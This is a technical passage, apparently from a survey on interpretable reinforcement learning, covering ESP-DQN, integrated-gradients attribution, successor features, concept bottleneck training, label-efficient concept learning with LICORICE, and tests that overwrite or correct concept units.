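In an invented example, the racing agent correctly predicts 10 metres of progress, and its combining function multiplies this by 0.5 to get a Q-value of 5, but the target is 8. If the reward loss could change both networks, training might raise the progress prediction to 16 and leave the multiplier alone. The Q-value would then be correct, but the unit named "progress" would be 6 metres too high. ESP-DQN avoids this because its reward loss can change only the combining function, for instance by raising the multiplier to 0.8.

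So the reward loss can't make a named unit encode whatever helps the agent win instead of what its name describes. The loss still affects the GVFs indirectly, since a change in the Q-values can change the policy whose future the GVFs predict, but they are supposed to track such changes.

The separation doesn't ensure that the predictions are accurate or that the combining function uses all of them, and it doesn't prevent the combining function from exploiting their errors. If the "fuel use" prediction were too high over rough ground, the combining function could learn to treat an odd fuel value as a sign of rough ground. An explanation would then wrongly attribute a decision based on terrain to fuel use.

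### What the convergence theorem requires

Lin and colleagues prove convergence for ESP-Table, a version that uses tables instead of networks. One table stores a list of GVFs for each state-action pair. The combining function uses a rule such as rounding to sort the possible lists into a finite number of cells, each of which stores one Q-value.

Two actions whose predictions fall into the same cell must share a Q-value, even if their correct Q-values differ. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming what Lin and colleagues call Bellman sufficiency. This assumption requires that, after one exact round of updates to both the GVFs and the Q-values, any two state-action pairs in the same cell have equal Q-values. It must hold for every possible ESP model, including the poor ones that occur early in training.

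For example, suppose the only named features of a spacecraft's landing are fuel use and flight time. A gentle landing and a crash could use the same fuel and take the same time, so they would share a cell despite their very different rewards. Adding "safe landing" as a third named feature would put them in different cells.

The theorem also needs the standard conditions for Q-learning and a sorting rule that sends sufficiently similar lists to the same cell. Ordinary rounding breaks this last condition at the boundaries between cells, so in effect no GVF may settle exactly on a boundary. Given all this, the theorem states that for any tolerance there is an interval K between refreshes of the older copy such that, with probability 1:

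- the agent's policy converges to the optimal policy, and
- every GVF ends up within the tolerance of its true value under that policy.

The proof breaks the circularity by treating each interval between refreshes separately. Within an interval, the targets come from a fixed policy, so the GVFs can settle. They then stop moving between cells, and each cell of the combining function receives consistent targets. Each interval therefore approximates one exact round of updates. If the approximation is close enough, the policy eventually becomes optimal and stays optimal, after which the GVFs only have to learn the future of one unchanging policy.

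This guarantee is weaker than the one for drQ, whose components converge to their exact values. Lin and colleagues leave open whether a stronger result holds when the copy is refreshed at every step. The theorem, like drQ's, doesn't cover neural networks.

### Splitting a preference into contributions

When an action's value is a sum, each named part contributes the difference between its values for the two actions. A trained combining function can make the effect of one prediction depend on the others, so explaining the preference requires a rule for dividing it among the predictions. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output.

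The method starts at the rejected action's predictions, y, and moves in a straight line to the chosen action's predictions, x. Along the way it records how steeply the Q-value rises with each prediction. The contribution of feature i is the difference in its prediction multiplied by the average slope:

contribution_i = (x_i − y_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (y + α(x − y)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the rejected action to 1 at the chosen one.

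In an invented game with two features, damage to the enemy base (D) and surviving friendly units (S), the combining function is C = D × S. Attacking has predictions D = 4 and S = 3, for a Q-value of 12. Waiting has predictions D = 2 and S = 1, for a Q-value of 2. The preference for attacking over waiting is the difference, 10.

- Damage: the slope with respect to D is S, which rises from 1 to 3 along the line and averages 2. The difference in D is 2, so the contribution is 2 × 2 = 4.
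- Survivors: the slope with respect to S is D, which rises from 2 to 4 and averages 3. The difference in S is 2, so the contribution is 2 × 3 = 6.

The contributions add up to 10, which is exactly the preference. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the sum always equals the preference when the function is smooth almost everywhere, as ordinary networks are. Lin and colleagues approximated each integral with 30 steps, so their sums have a small numerical error. They then shortened long lists of contributions with the MSX from the previous section.

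Other routes between the two actions also give exact sums. One could change damage first and survivors afterwards, or the reverse:

| Route from waiting to attacking | Damage | Survivors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Damage first, then survivors | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Survivors first, then damage | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Damage is the smaller reason in two rows and the larger one in the third. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. Averaging over all the orders in which the inputs can change is a reasonable alternative, but it can give different results. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two inputs, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients, which follows the straight line, gives all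 the credit to the first input, while averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

### What an exact sum leaves open

The arithmetic would be just as exact if someone swapped the labels "damage" and "survivors", or if the damage prediction were badly wrong, because the method divides up whatever the combining function computes from the numbers it receives. Lin and colleagues call such an explanation sound, meaning that it fully accounts for the agent's preference, but a sound explanation can still use inaccurate names.

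Contributions that add up exactly are also a poor guide to what would happen if a prediction changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately flexible models, methods like integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting such changes. Suppose a Q-value depends only on speed and is 0 at speed 0, 5 at speed 3 and 4 at speed 4. Comparing speed 4 with speed 0 gives speed a contribution of +4, yet slowing to speed 3 would raise the Q-value. Linear combining functions don't have this problem. For others, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model many times, which is easy in an ESP agent because the combining function has few inputs.

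The accuracy of a GVF can be hard to check. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, trained two GVFs in a walled pen in Minecraft to predict whether the agent would touch a wall if it reached out. One learned from 100 pixels of the agent's view. The other received only a constant number, so it couldn't see the wall and predicted a touch only when the agent was already touching it. By a standard running measure of error, averaged over 30 trials, the second, useless GVF looked better. The researchers then used each "touch" prediction to train further predictions about walls to the left and right. Errors in the two resulting sets of predictions accumulated at about the same rate, although the predictions themselves were very different.

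That measure estimates how much a GVF still has to learn from its own inputs, and an agent without a simulator may have few other measures available. Lin and colleagues had simulators, so they could use a stronger test.

### Results in three games

They trained ESP agents in three environments:

- CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. One version had 8 features for safe ranges of position, speed and angle, and another had 12, including the ways an episode can end.
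- Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The features included distance to the goal, velocity, tilt, contact of each leg, engine use and safe landing.
- Tug of War, where two players buy units for two lanes over at most 40 waves and try to destroy one of the opponent's bases. A player can face thousands of possible purchases. One agent had 17 features: damage to each of four bases by each of three unit types, four indicators of which base finishes weakest, and one for reaching the last wave. Another had 131, which added fights between unit types, surviving units and income.

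Lin and colleagues compared ESP with two baselines. "DQN-full" had the same two networks in sequence as ESP but learned from reward alone, so nothing tied its middle layer to named features. "Vanilla DQN" connected the combining network directly to the raw input. They ran each agent ten times from scratch.

In CartPole and Lunar Lander, all the agents reached statistically indistinguishable final performance after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents performed as well as the baselines or better. The 17-feature ESP agent consistently approached a 100% win rate and was more stable than the 131-feature one. DQN-full consistently failed to learn with a 17-unit middle layer, and learned more slowly than ESP with 131 units.

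Lin and colleagues suspect that a layer of 17 numbers was too narrow to train with reward alone, which fits the better result with 131. Training on features gave the layer a signal from every experience, while the reward arrived only at the end of a game. The comparison doesn't show that meaningful names were responsible, because nobody trained an agent on 17 arbitrary measurements of the game, which might also have helped. The win rate also comes from games against one fixed opponent, the one the agent trained against, with 10 games per evaluation in each run.

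To test the predictions, Lin and colleagues took the agent's policy at successive points in training, ran it in the simulator from a set of test states, and added up the features that accumulated. They did this for every action, including those the agent would reject, because the explanations compare chosen actions with rejected ones. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three environments. In CartPole it rose at first, because a bad agent drops the pole almost at once, which makes its future easy to predict.

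This is better evidence of accuracy than drDQN's safe landings, since it measures the named values directly in networks with several layers. But the test states came from the agent's own play, so the result is little evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar situations. The average error can also be low even when predictions of rare events are poor, which may be the case here because most of the 131 features are zero most of the time.

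### Successor features and the football study

If the combining function is a weighted sum, the ESP formula becomes one that researchers had already developed for transfer between tasks. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …. The Q-value is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals, which they call successor features. If the reward changes, for instance because the prices of goods change, the agent can keep its predictions and replace only the weights. Most work has used successor features for this kind of transfer, according to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026).

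The features used in successor representations don't need names. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method that learns them with two losses, one for predicting the reward and one for reconstructing the state. Neither loss ties a feature to a human concept.

The football study from the previous section, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, does use named features. It adds up their expected totals with hand-set weights of 1.0 for shot value, −0.5 for the end of a possession and 0.2 for the time the ball spends in the attacking third. The data come from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. The targets use the action the player took next in the recording, so the predictions don't depend on the model's own choices, which avoids ESP's circularity. The resulting values rate the players' moves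 but don't explain why the players made them.

An earlier type of model, given the same description of the game, rated running forward as the best move in 99.21% of situations away from the ball. The new model's ratings were much more varied. Of the nine possible moves, the one it most often rated best accounted for 17.63% of situations. More varied ratings aren't necessarily correct, though, and the named features may not be the cause of the difference, because the two models also differ in architecture, reward and training, and the study didn't test these components separately.

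The study also compared each team's average Q-value with its expected goals for the season, which measure the quality of its scoring chances. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the new model and −0.37 for the old one. With only 20 teams, a correlation weaker than about 0.45 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance.

Five seconds with the ball in the attacking third add 50 × 0.2 = 10 to each attacker's value, far more than any single shot, even though shot value has five times the weight. This is because a shot counts once, while the model credits every attacking player ten times a second for as long as the ball is in that third. When the researchers raised the weight for time in the attacking third from 0.2 to 1.0 in one example, the best-rated run changed from backward-right to forward-right.

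### The cost and coverage of hand-made features

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that supplying features by hand is controversial in deep learning, which appeals partly because networks find their own. They argue that it is worthwhile where people need informative explanations, and they describe a way to limit the work involved. The designer takes the variables the environment already uses for its state and reward, and adds simple indicators of how an episode can end.

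The recipe works well in games, where the program already tracks every quantity. A robot with only a camera has no counter for "damage to the left wheel", so somebody would have to build a detector or label recordings. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids much of this work by training separate models to estimate how each source of reward influences the agent's values. The method needs few structured inputs and places no restrictions on the agent. But the agent doesn't use these models to choose its actions, so they have the same weakness as side outputs.

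Coverage is harder to fix, because everything that matters to the decision has to pass through the named predictions, and a designer can't easily check Bellman sufficiency in a large game. Naming the reward as a feature would be enough to represent the right Q-values, but the explanation would again be that the agent expects more reward. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) finds that existing ways of choosing features rest on "somewhat heuristic arguments", and derives optimal features for certain families of tasks. These are eigenfunctions, which are unnamed patterns calculated from how the environment moves between states.

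## Training experiments with layers of labelled concepts

No program records the number of bone spurs in an x-ray, so people have to label examples by hand. Networks that learn from such labels usually have a concept bottleneck, a layer of concept units meant to carry all the information used in the final decision. These units describe the current input, whereas the GVFs in the previous section predict the future.

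### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues write the network as two functions in sequence, ŷ = f(g(x)). The first, g, turns the input x into one number for each named concept. The second, f, is the combining function, which computes the answer ŷ from those numbers alone. Each training example has an input x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. There are therefore two losses: L_C for errors in the concepts and L_Y for errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

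- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The combining function learns from the true labels and receives g's predictions only after training.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then keeps it fixed and fits f by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to an error in the answer.

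Suppose g outputs a bone spur grade of 1 whenever radiologists would assign a 2. After independent training, f treats this 1 as a radiologist's 1 and underestimates the arthritis. In sequential training, f can learn that an output of 1 goes with more severe disease, but the spur unit still outputs 1. Joint training can also change the spur unit's output, though not necessarily towards 2. If an output of 3 led to better arthritis grades, training would move the output towards 3 until the concept loss outweighed the gain.

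Only joint training lets the final task change the concept units' outputs. As λ approaches 0, joint training approaches ordinary training without concept labels, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training. The ESP agents in the previous section follow the sequential principle, since their reward loss changes only the combining function.

### Accuracy on knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The x-rays had grades for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The photographs came from the 200-species task mentioned earlier and had 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours. The x-ray figures below are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are percentages of wrong predictions.

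| Training | Arthritis grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The standard network has no concept units, so its last two figures come from simple linear models that the researchers fitted afterwards to read the concepts from its layers.

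The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. A likely reason is that radiologists use these same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the list is close to complete by definition, while no such rule defines a bird species. Small errors also add up. With an error rate of 3.4% per attribute, the model gets about four of the 112 attributes wrong in the average photograph.

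Koh and colleagues replaced the original noisy labels for bird attributes with the majority label for each species, so the labels don't always match the photograph. If most crows have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled as showing black wings, even one where the wings are hidden. A network could therefore score well by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes. The low error shows that the units match the species' typical attributes, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to the wing in the picture.

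Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard network did with all of them. The birds showed no comparable saving. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified linear case with k concepts and d input numbers, where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the answer. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

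((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise one tenth of the answer noise, this is 0.1. If the two kinds of noise are equal, it is about 0.5. The analysis assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

The bottleneck clearly helped in one artificial test. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck networks. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The researchers caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between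 training and testing.

### Why agents need labels throughout training

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applies joint training to agents by replacing the answer loss with a reward loss, so the total loss is L_RL + λL_C. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) use the same approach for teams of robots that play tag. In their experiments, a program supplied the true concept values throughout training.

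That is a serious limitation because an agent's training data depends on its policy, unlike a classifier's fixed set of photographs. An agent that hasn't yet learned to unlock a door rarely reaches the states beyond it. If the designer uses all the labels at the start, the "door open" unit has almost nothing to learn from. Labelling every state avoids this problem but takes millions of labels.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, describe a method that spreads a small budget of labels over the whole of training. It divides the budget equally among a few rounds, between two and five in most of their experiments. Each round has five steps:

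1. Run the current policy and keep a random sample of the states it visits, 2% or 10% of them depending on the game. Successive frames are nearly identical, so skipping most of them gives more variety. The sample contains four to ten times as many states as the round can afford to label.
2. Train five separate concept networks on the labels collected so far and apply them to the sample.
3. Request labels for the states on which the five disagree most. If three networks put the key in column 2, one in column 3 and one in column 4, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For continuous concepts, the measure is the variance of the five predictions. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in batches until the round's budget runs out.
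4. Train the agent's own concept network g on all the labels so far.
5. Freeze g and train the combining function f with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting policy collects the states for the next round.

Because g stays frozen in step 5, this is sequential training, repeated as the policy improves.

### Label budgets and results for LICORICE

Ye and colleagues tested the method on five games with image input: PixelCartPole, an image version of CartPole; DoorKey, in which the agent fetches a key to unlock a door; DynamicObstacles, in which it avoids moving balls; and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The concepts are mostly positions, directions and speeds. Each label gives the value of every concept in one state, so 300 labels in DoorKey, which has 12 concepts, contain 3,600 values.

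The comparison method is joint training with a label for every state. In the table, reward is given as a share of the score reached by an agent that received the true concept values directly. Concept error is the percentage of concept predictions that are wrong, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

| Game | Labels: LICORICE / full | Reward: LICORICE / full | Concept error: LICORICE / full |
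|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 / 4 million | 100% / 100% | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| DoorKey | 300 / 4 million | 99% / 100% | 5% / 0% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 / 1 million | 99% / 97% | 0% / 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 / 15 million | 100% / 100% | 5% / 0% |
| Pong | 5,000 / 10 million | 100% / 100% | 24% / 0% |

Ye and colleagues matched the reward of full labelling with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. In PixelCartPole and Pong, the reference score is the highest possible, so the bottleneck did not reduce performance there. In the other games, the comparison can't show whether an agent without a bottleneck would have done better.

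In Pong, the agent's reward was a poor guide to the accuracy of its concepts. With only 1,000 labels, the agent reached 99% of the reference reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may be near misses that hardly matter for play, because each concept has dozens or hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counts as correct.

The timing and choice of labels made a large difference in some games. In PixelCartPole, an agent that used its 500 labels on the first 500 states reached 23% of the reference reward, and LICORICE with a single round reached 53%. In DoorKey, leaving out the random thinning in step 1 lowered the reward from 99% to 78%. Leaving out the selection by disagreement had its largest effect in DynamicObstacles, where reward fell to 58%. That result is too noisy to show much, since the standard deviation over five runs was 53 points, and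 a simpler method that chose states at random reached 98%.

The labels in these main experiments came from the games' source code or memory, not from people. Ye and colleagues treat them as a stand-in for a perfect human annotator. Human annotators make mistakes and get tired, so the savings in labels are more certain than the final accuracy.

### Vision-language models as labellers

Ye and colleagues also replaced the perfect labels with labels from the model GPT-4o, which they gave screenshots and detailed instructions for reporting each concept. Agents trained on these labels reached 88% of the reference reward in DynamicObstacles and 83% in DoorKey, but only 22% in Boxing, 13% in Pong and 6% in PixelCartPole.

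GPT-4o located the cart in PixelCartPole accurately but was poor at estimating the pole's speed of rotation, which requires comparing several frames. In DoorKey it was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of images, and in Pong it almost never gave the exact position of the ball. Extra labels from an inaccurate labeller didn't necessarily help. In Boxing, reward fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000.

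GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. The approach has spread since then. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, a language model lists the concepts from a task description, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 marks which ones hold in each image. These concepts still have names before training, although a model chose them.

Researchers still treat labels from vision-language models with caution. *CDE* (2025) uses such a model's outputs as noisy training signals and doesn't feed them directly to the policy. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that these labels can lower the quality of the concepts in image classifiers. Adding human labels for as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than the model's labels alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*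 (2025) reduces the labelling needed by requesting the individual concept labels expected to be most informative.

### What happens when the list is incomplete

An agent with a strict bottleneck must treat two states identically if they have the same concept values. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) illustrates this with four positions in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent earns 1 point per step at positions 1 and 3 and nothing at 2 and 4, and it can stay or move. With the concept "even number", it can stay at odd positions and move from even ones, and it earns 9.5. With the concept "divisible by 3", it can't distinguish position 1, where it should stay, from 2 and 4, where it should move, and it earns 9.1.

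They also give a general bound. Let ε be the largest difference in the optimal Q-value of any action between two states that share the same concept values. The best policy based on those concepts then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy. This extends the idea behind Bellman sufficiency, which required states in the same cell to have equal Q-values, to cases where they are only similar. But the bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 it equals 20,000ε, so a difference of just 0.01 allows a loss of 200. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 point per step, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, and the bound says nothing.

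In CartPole, an agent with two yes-or-no concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. It reached 77 with three concepts that were 95% accurate, but at 85% accuracy it scored no higher than 43, whatever number of concepts was tested. In MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, more accurate concepts mainly made training faster, while adding concepts raised the final score. A designer therefore can't rely on accurate labels to make up for a missing concept.

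Raman and colleagues use the same idea to choose concepts from a longer list of candidates, keeping those that separate states with different Q-values. With perfect concept values, this method beat three simpler selection methods in four of five environments, by 5% to 159%, but did poorly in Pong. It needs Q-values from an agent already trained without a bottleneck, and it can't add a concept that isn't on the list.

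A list of concepts that is complete enough for good play may still be poor for explanation. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) propose in *State2Explanation* that a concept should come from human knowledge of the task, relate to the task's goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but "knight on A4" doesn't. Most concepts in the LICORICE experiments, such as the agent's column on a grid, are easy to label but would fail the condition about the goal, because a person would still have to work out why the column mattered. The concepts in *State2Explanation* meet all three conditions, but the agent's policy doesn't compute its actions from them. They affect the policy only during training, by determining when the agent earns extra reward.

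### Adding unnamed units

The usual remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is to add unnamed units beside the concept units and let the combining function use both. The tag experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues show how much performance this can recover. The defending team had five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was in range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and the direction and distance of each opponent. The table gives the share of simulated games the defenders won.

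| Network | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts, no unnamed units | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Direction and distance removed | 23% | 27% | not tested |
| Direction and distance removed, unnamed units added | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% |

With the full list, the bottleneck greatly improved performance. The network without concepts received the same observations, including every robot's position and orientation, but failed to learn to use them. The labels evidently helped training. Nobody tested a network with the same concepts as a side output, so the experiment can't show whether passing the decision through them was also necessary.

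The unnamed units recovered about half of the lost performance in the smallest games and almost none in the largest. They also made training unreliable. Each figure in the table's third row averages only two training runs, and the standard deviation in the two-against-two games was 35 percentage points. Some runs came close to the team with the full list and others did much worse.

Unnamed units can restore performance, but they let information bypass the named ones, which weakens the explanation. They may also carry a second copy of a named concept. On real robots, correcting the concepts helped the team without unnamed units but not the team with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that a network with more unnamed units relies less on the named ones, but they leave measuring this to future work.

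They try to prevent duplication by removing correlations between the named and unnamed units. This prevents only simple copies. If a robot's offset from a target is equally likely to be left (negative) or right (positive), the offset and its square have zero correlation, although the square gives the exact distance to the target. They also apply the method only partially, because the full version made training less stable.

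In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) argues that a complete list of concepts is unrealistic for agents. For a simulated robot arm, he builds the bottleneck into a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Most of the named concepts are objects that may be in the scene, such as a bowl or a cup. One unnamed part represents everything else, and an added loss penalizes its similarity to the named parts.

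The concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how common each object is. A unit that always predicted "absent" would be 95% accurate for an object that appears in 5% of scenes. After training, Balloch changed the task. When the arm had to grasp a different object, the model with named concepts adapted better than the same architecture without concept labels. When only the starting position of the object or the arm changed, the two models adapted about equally well. The concepts named the objects present but not their positions, so the benefit was limited to what the designer had named.

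### Concepts discovered during training

All the training results so far concern concepts named in advance. Some recent systems instead learn their concepts during training, which avoids the work of labelling data and listing concepts. These systems have bottlenecks, but the units in them are not annotation concepts, and their results are not evidence that a network can work well with a vocabulary chosen by a person.

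*AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of patterns that another method extracted from a trained network. It adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing whichever best accounts for the remaining disagreements with an unrestricted classifier. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the bottlenecks were smaller than those of other label-free methods, and their accuracy was close to the unrestricted classifier's.

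*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for teams of agents. Each agent compresses its history into a fixed number of concept slots and computes its action values from these. The slots are trained to help reconstruct observations, predict the next concepts and win, but no loss ties a slot to a human name. On difficult StarCraft maps, the teams won more often than those trained with established methods, and won over 90% of games on one map. Performance on that map dropped sharply with 8 slots instead of 16 or 24, so a list of concepts discovered during training can also be too short.

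Sun and colleagues attach meanings to the slots after training. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as an ally's state, and then match every part to a different slot. Every part gets a match, even if no slot corresponds cleanly to it. In one game they describe, activity in slot 9 rose just as the team began a counter-attack. They had matched this slot to a particular enemy unit, but the match held only for that training run, so a developer who retrained the team would have to work out the meanings again.

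## Tests that overwrite or remove a concept

A concept unit can be accurate and lie on the path to the decision, yet hardly affect the decision. Researchers test how much the decision depends on the unit by changing the unit's value while keeping the input fixed.

In an intervention, testers overwrite the unit's value and see whether the decision changes. If the racing agent's crash gauge reads 0.9, a tester can set it to 0.1 while keeping the camera image the same, and check whether the car still swerves. In an ablation, testers remove the unit's information, for example by fixing its value at the average or shuffling its values between situations, and measure how much worse the network performs.

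The two tests can give different results. Overwriting a unit that selects between two equally good routes would change many decisions, even though ablating it would not hurt performance. A unit that triggers emergency braking might change one decision in a thousand when overwritten, but ablating it could end most races in a crash.

If overwriting a unit's value changes the decision, the decision depends on that value. The unit may still be misnamed, like the rain detector that was mistaken for a crash gauge. Koh and colleagues therefore expect interventions to give meaningful results only if the unit also predicts its concept accurately on new data.

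### Plausible values and fair comparisons

The replacement value should be one that could occur in ordinary use. If the crash gauge normally ranges from 0 to 1, setting it to 50 may send the car off the road whatever the gauge measures. Some of Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers had units that output unbounded scores, so the researchers marked an attribute as absent or present by setting its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training.

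*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of overwrites at different strengths. The researchers tried to push an agent onto the longer of two routes by changing its internal representation of the squares ahead. They had found these representations after training, so they weren't annotation concepts. Weak changes often failed. Very strong ones often failed too, probably because they pushed the network's activity outside its normal range. Changing more squares helped when the changes were weak but did harm when they were strong.

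A value within the normal range can also be implausible for a particular input. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, selected bird photographs for which the network had already predicted every attribute correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But when they followed the common practice of setting an attribute to zero if the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, the classification error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with hidden wings still has black wings, and a zero for "black wings" is evidence for some other species.

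The same concern applies to the StarCraft teams of Sun and colleagues, whose concepts were discovered during training. When the researchers forced one slot to 0, a team's win rate fell from 100% to 0%. Forcing the same slot to 1 reduced it to 30%. For two other slots, the win rates were between 0% and 70%. The team clearly depends on these slots, but a slot stuck at an extreme is also an unusual input, and each figure comes from only ten games.

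Ablations need a comparison because removing almost anything from a network may harm it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) provides one for image classifiers. Removing the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction reduced accuracy to 12.87%, while removing three at random from those that had supported the prediction left it at 47.80%. Keeping only the top three preserved 79.16% accuracy, compared with 54.91% for three random ones.

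For agents, the comparison should also match concepts by how often they are active, because removing a concept that is active in half of all states can do damage in many more states than removing one active in 1% of them.

### Correcting mistaken concepts

The best-known interventions are corrections. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur and corrects the spur unit. In the experiments, a program took the radiologist's place and copied the true values from the dataset's labels.

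On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the network. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values.

This makes sense because the combining function of an independent bottleneck learns from true labels, which are what a correction supplies. In sequential training, the combining function adapts to the concept units' errors. If it has learned to treat a predicted bone spur grade of 1 as a radiologist's 2, correcting the 1 to a 2 may make it overestimate the arthritis.

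Joint training can make the mismatch worse. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 on the x-ray task, corrections slightly increased the error. For reasons the researchers could not explain, corrections also helped less when the combining function was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, even though the two versions had similar accuracy before correction.

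On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and skipped any that weren't visible in the photograph. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, and the independent bottleneck again benefited most. A joint network responded better to corrections when its units passed on probabilities instead of unbounded scores, but its error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%. *CBM-Bench* (2026) reports a related trade-off, in which networks with graded concept values were often more accurate than those with yes-or-no values but scored worse on "intervention risk", a rough measure of how cleanly the units represent their concepts.

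The order of corrections can matter as much as their number. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 bird attributes to halve the error when they went in random order, but only 12 when they started with the ones the network was least certain about.

Correcting every attribute reduced the error on birds to zero. Each bird's "true" attributes are the majority labels for its species, so supplying all of them nearly gives away the answer, which makes the result less impressive. For a black tern with unusual white underparts, a correction helped only if it changed the colour to black, even though the photograph showed white. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin diseases, about 29% of predictions were still wrong after every concept had been corrected.

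Corrections on SkinCon increased the error of sequential and joint networks, whichever concepts the researchers corrected first. *SL-CBM* (2026) also reports that corrections made two of three bird classifiers less accurate. These networks depend on their concept units, since correcting the units changed their accuracy, but they use the units' values in a way that doesn't match the units' names.

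Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) therefore tested both correct and deliberately wrong values in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*. If the combining function uses a unit as its name suggests, correct values should help and wrong values should hurt. Their results support this for networks with a plain bottleneck. Networks that represent each concept with a longer list of numbers gained less from correct values, possibly because those lists also let other information through. Each result comes from a single training run.

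Real people also make mistakes when they correct a network. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares three sources of corrections on a robot classification task. The table shows the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck after corrections from each source. Its accuracy started at 83.9%.

| Source of corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 97.3% |
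| Expert | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 87.5% |

With one correction per robot, the expert achieved about half the gain of the perfect source, and the language model achieved almost none. Most of the x-ray and bird results assume a perfect source.

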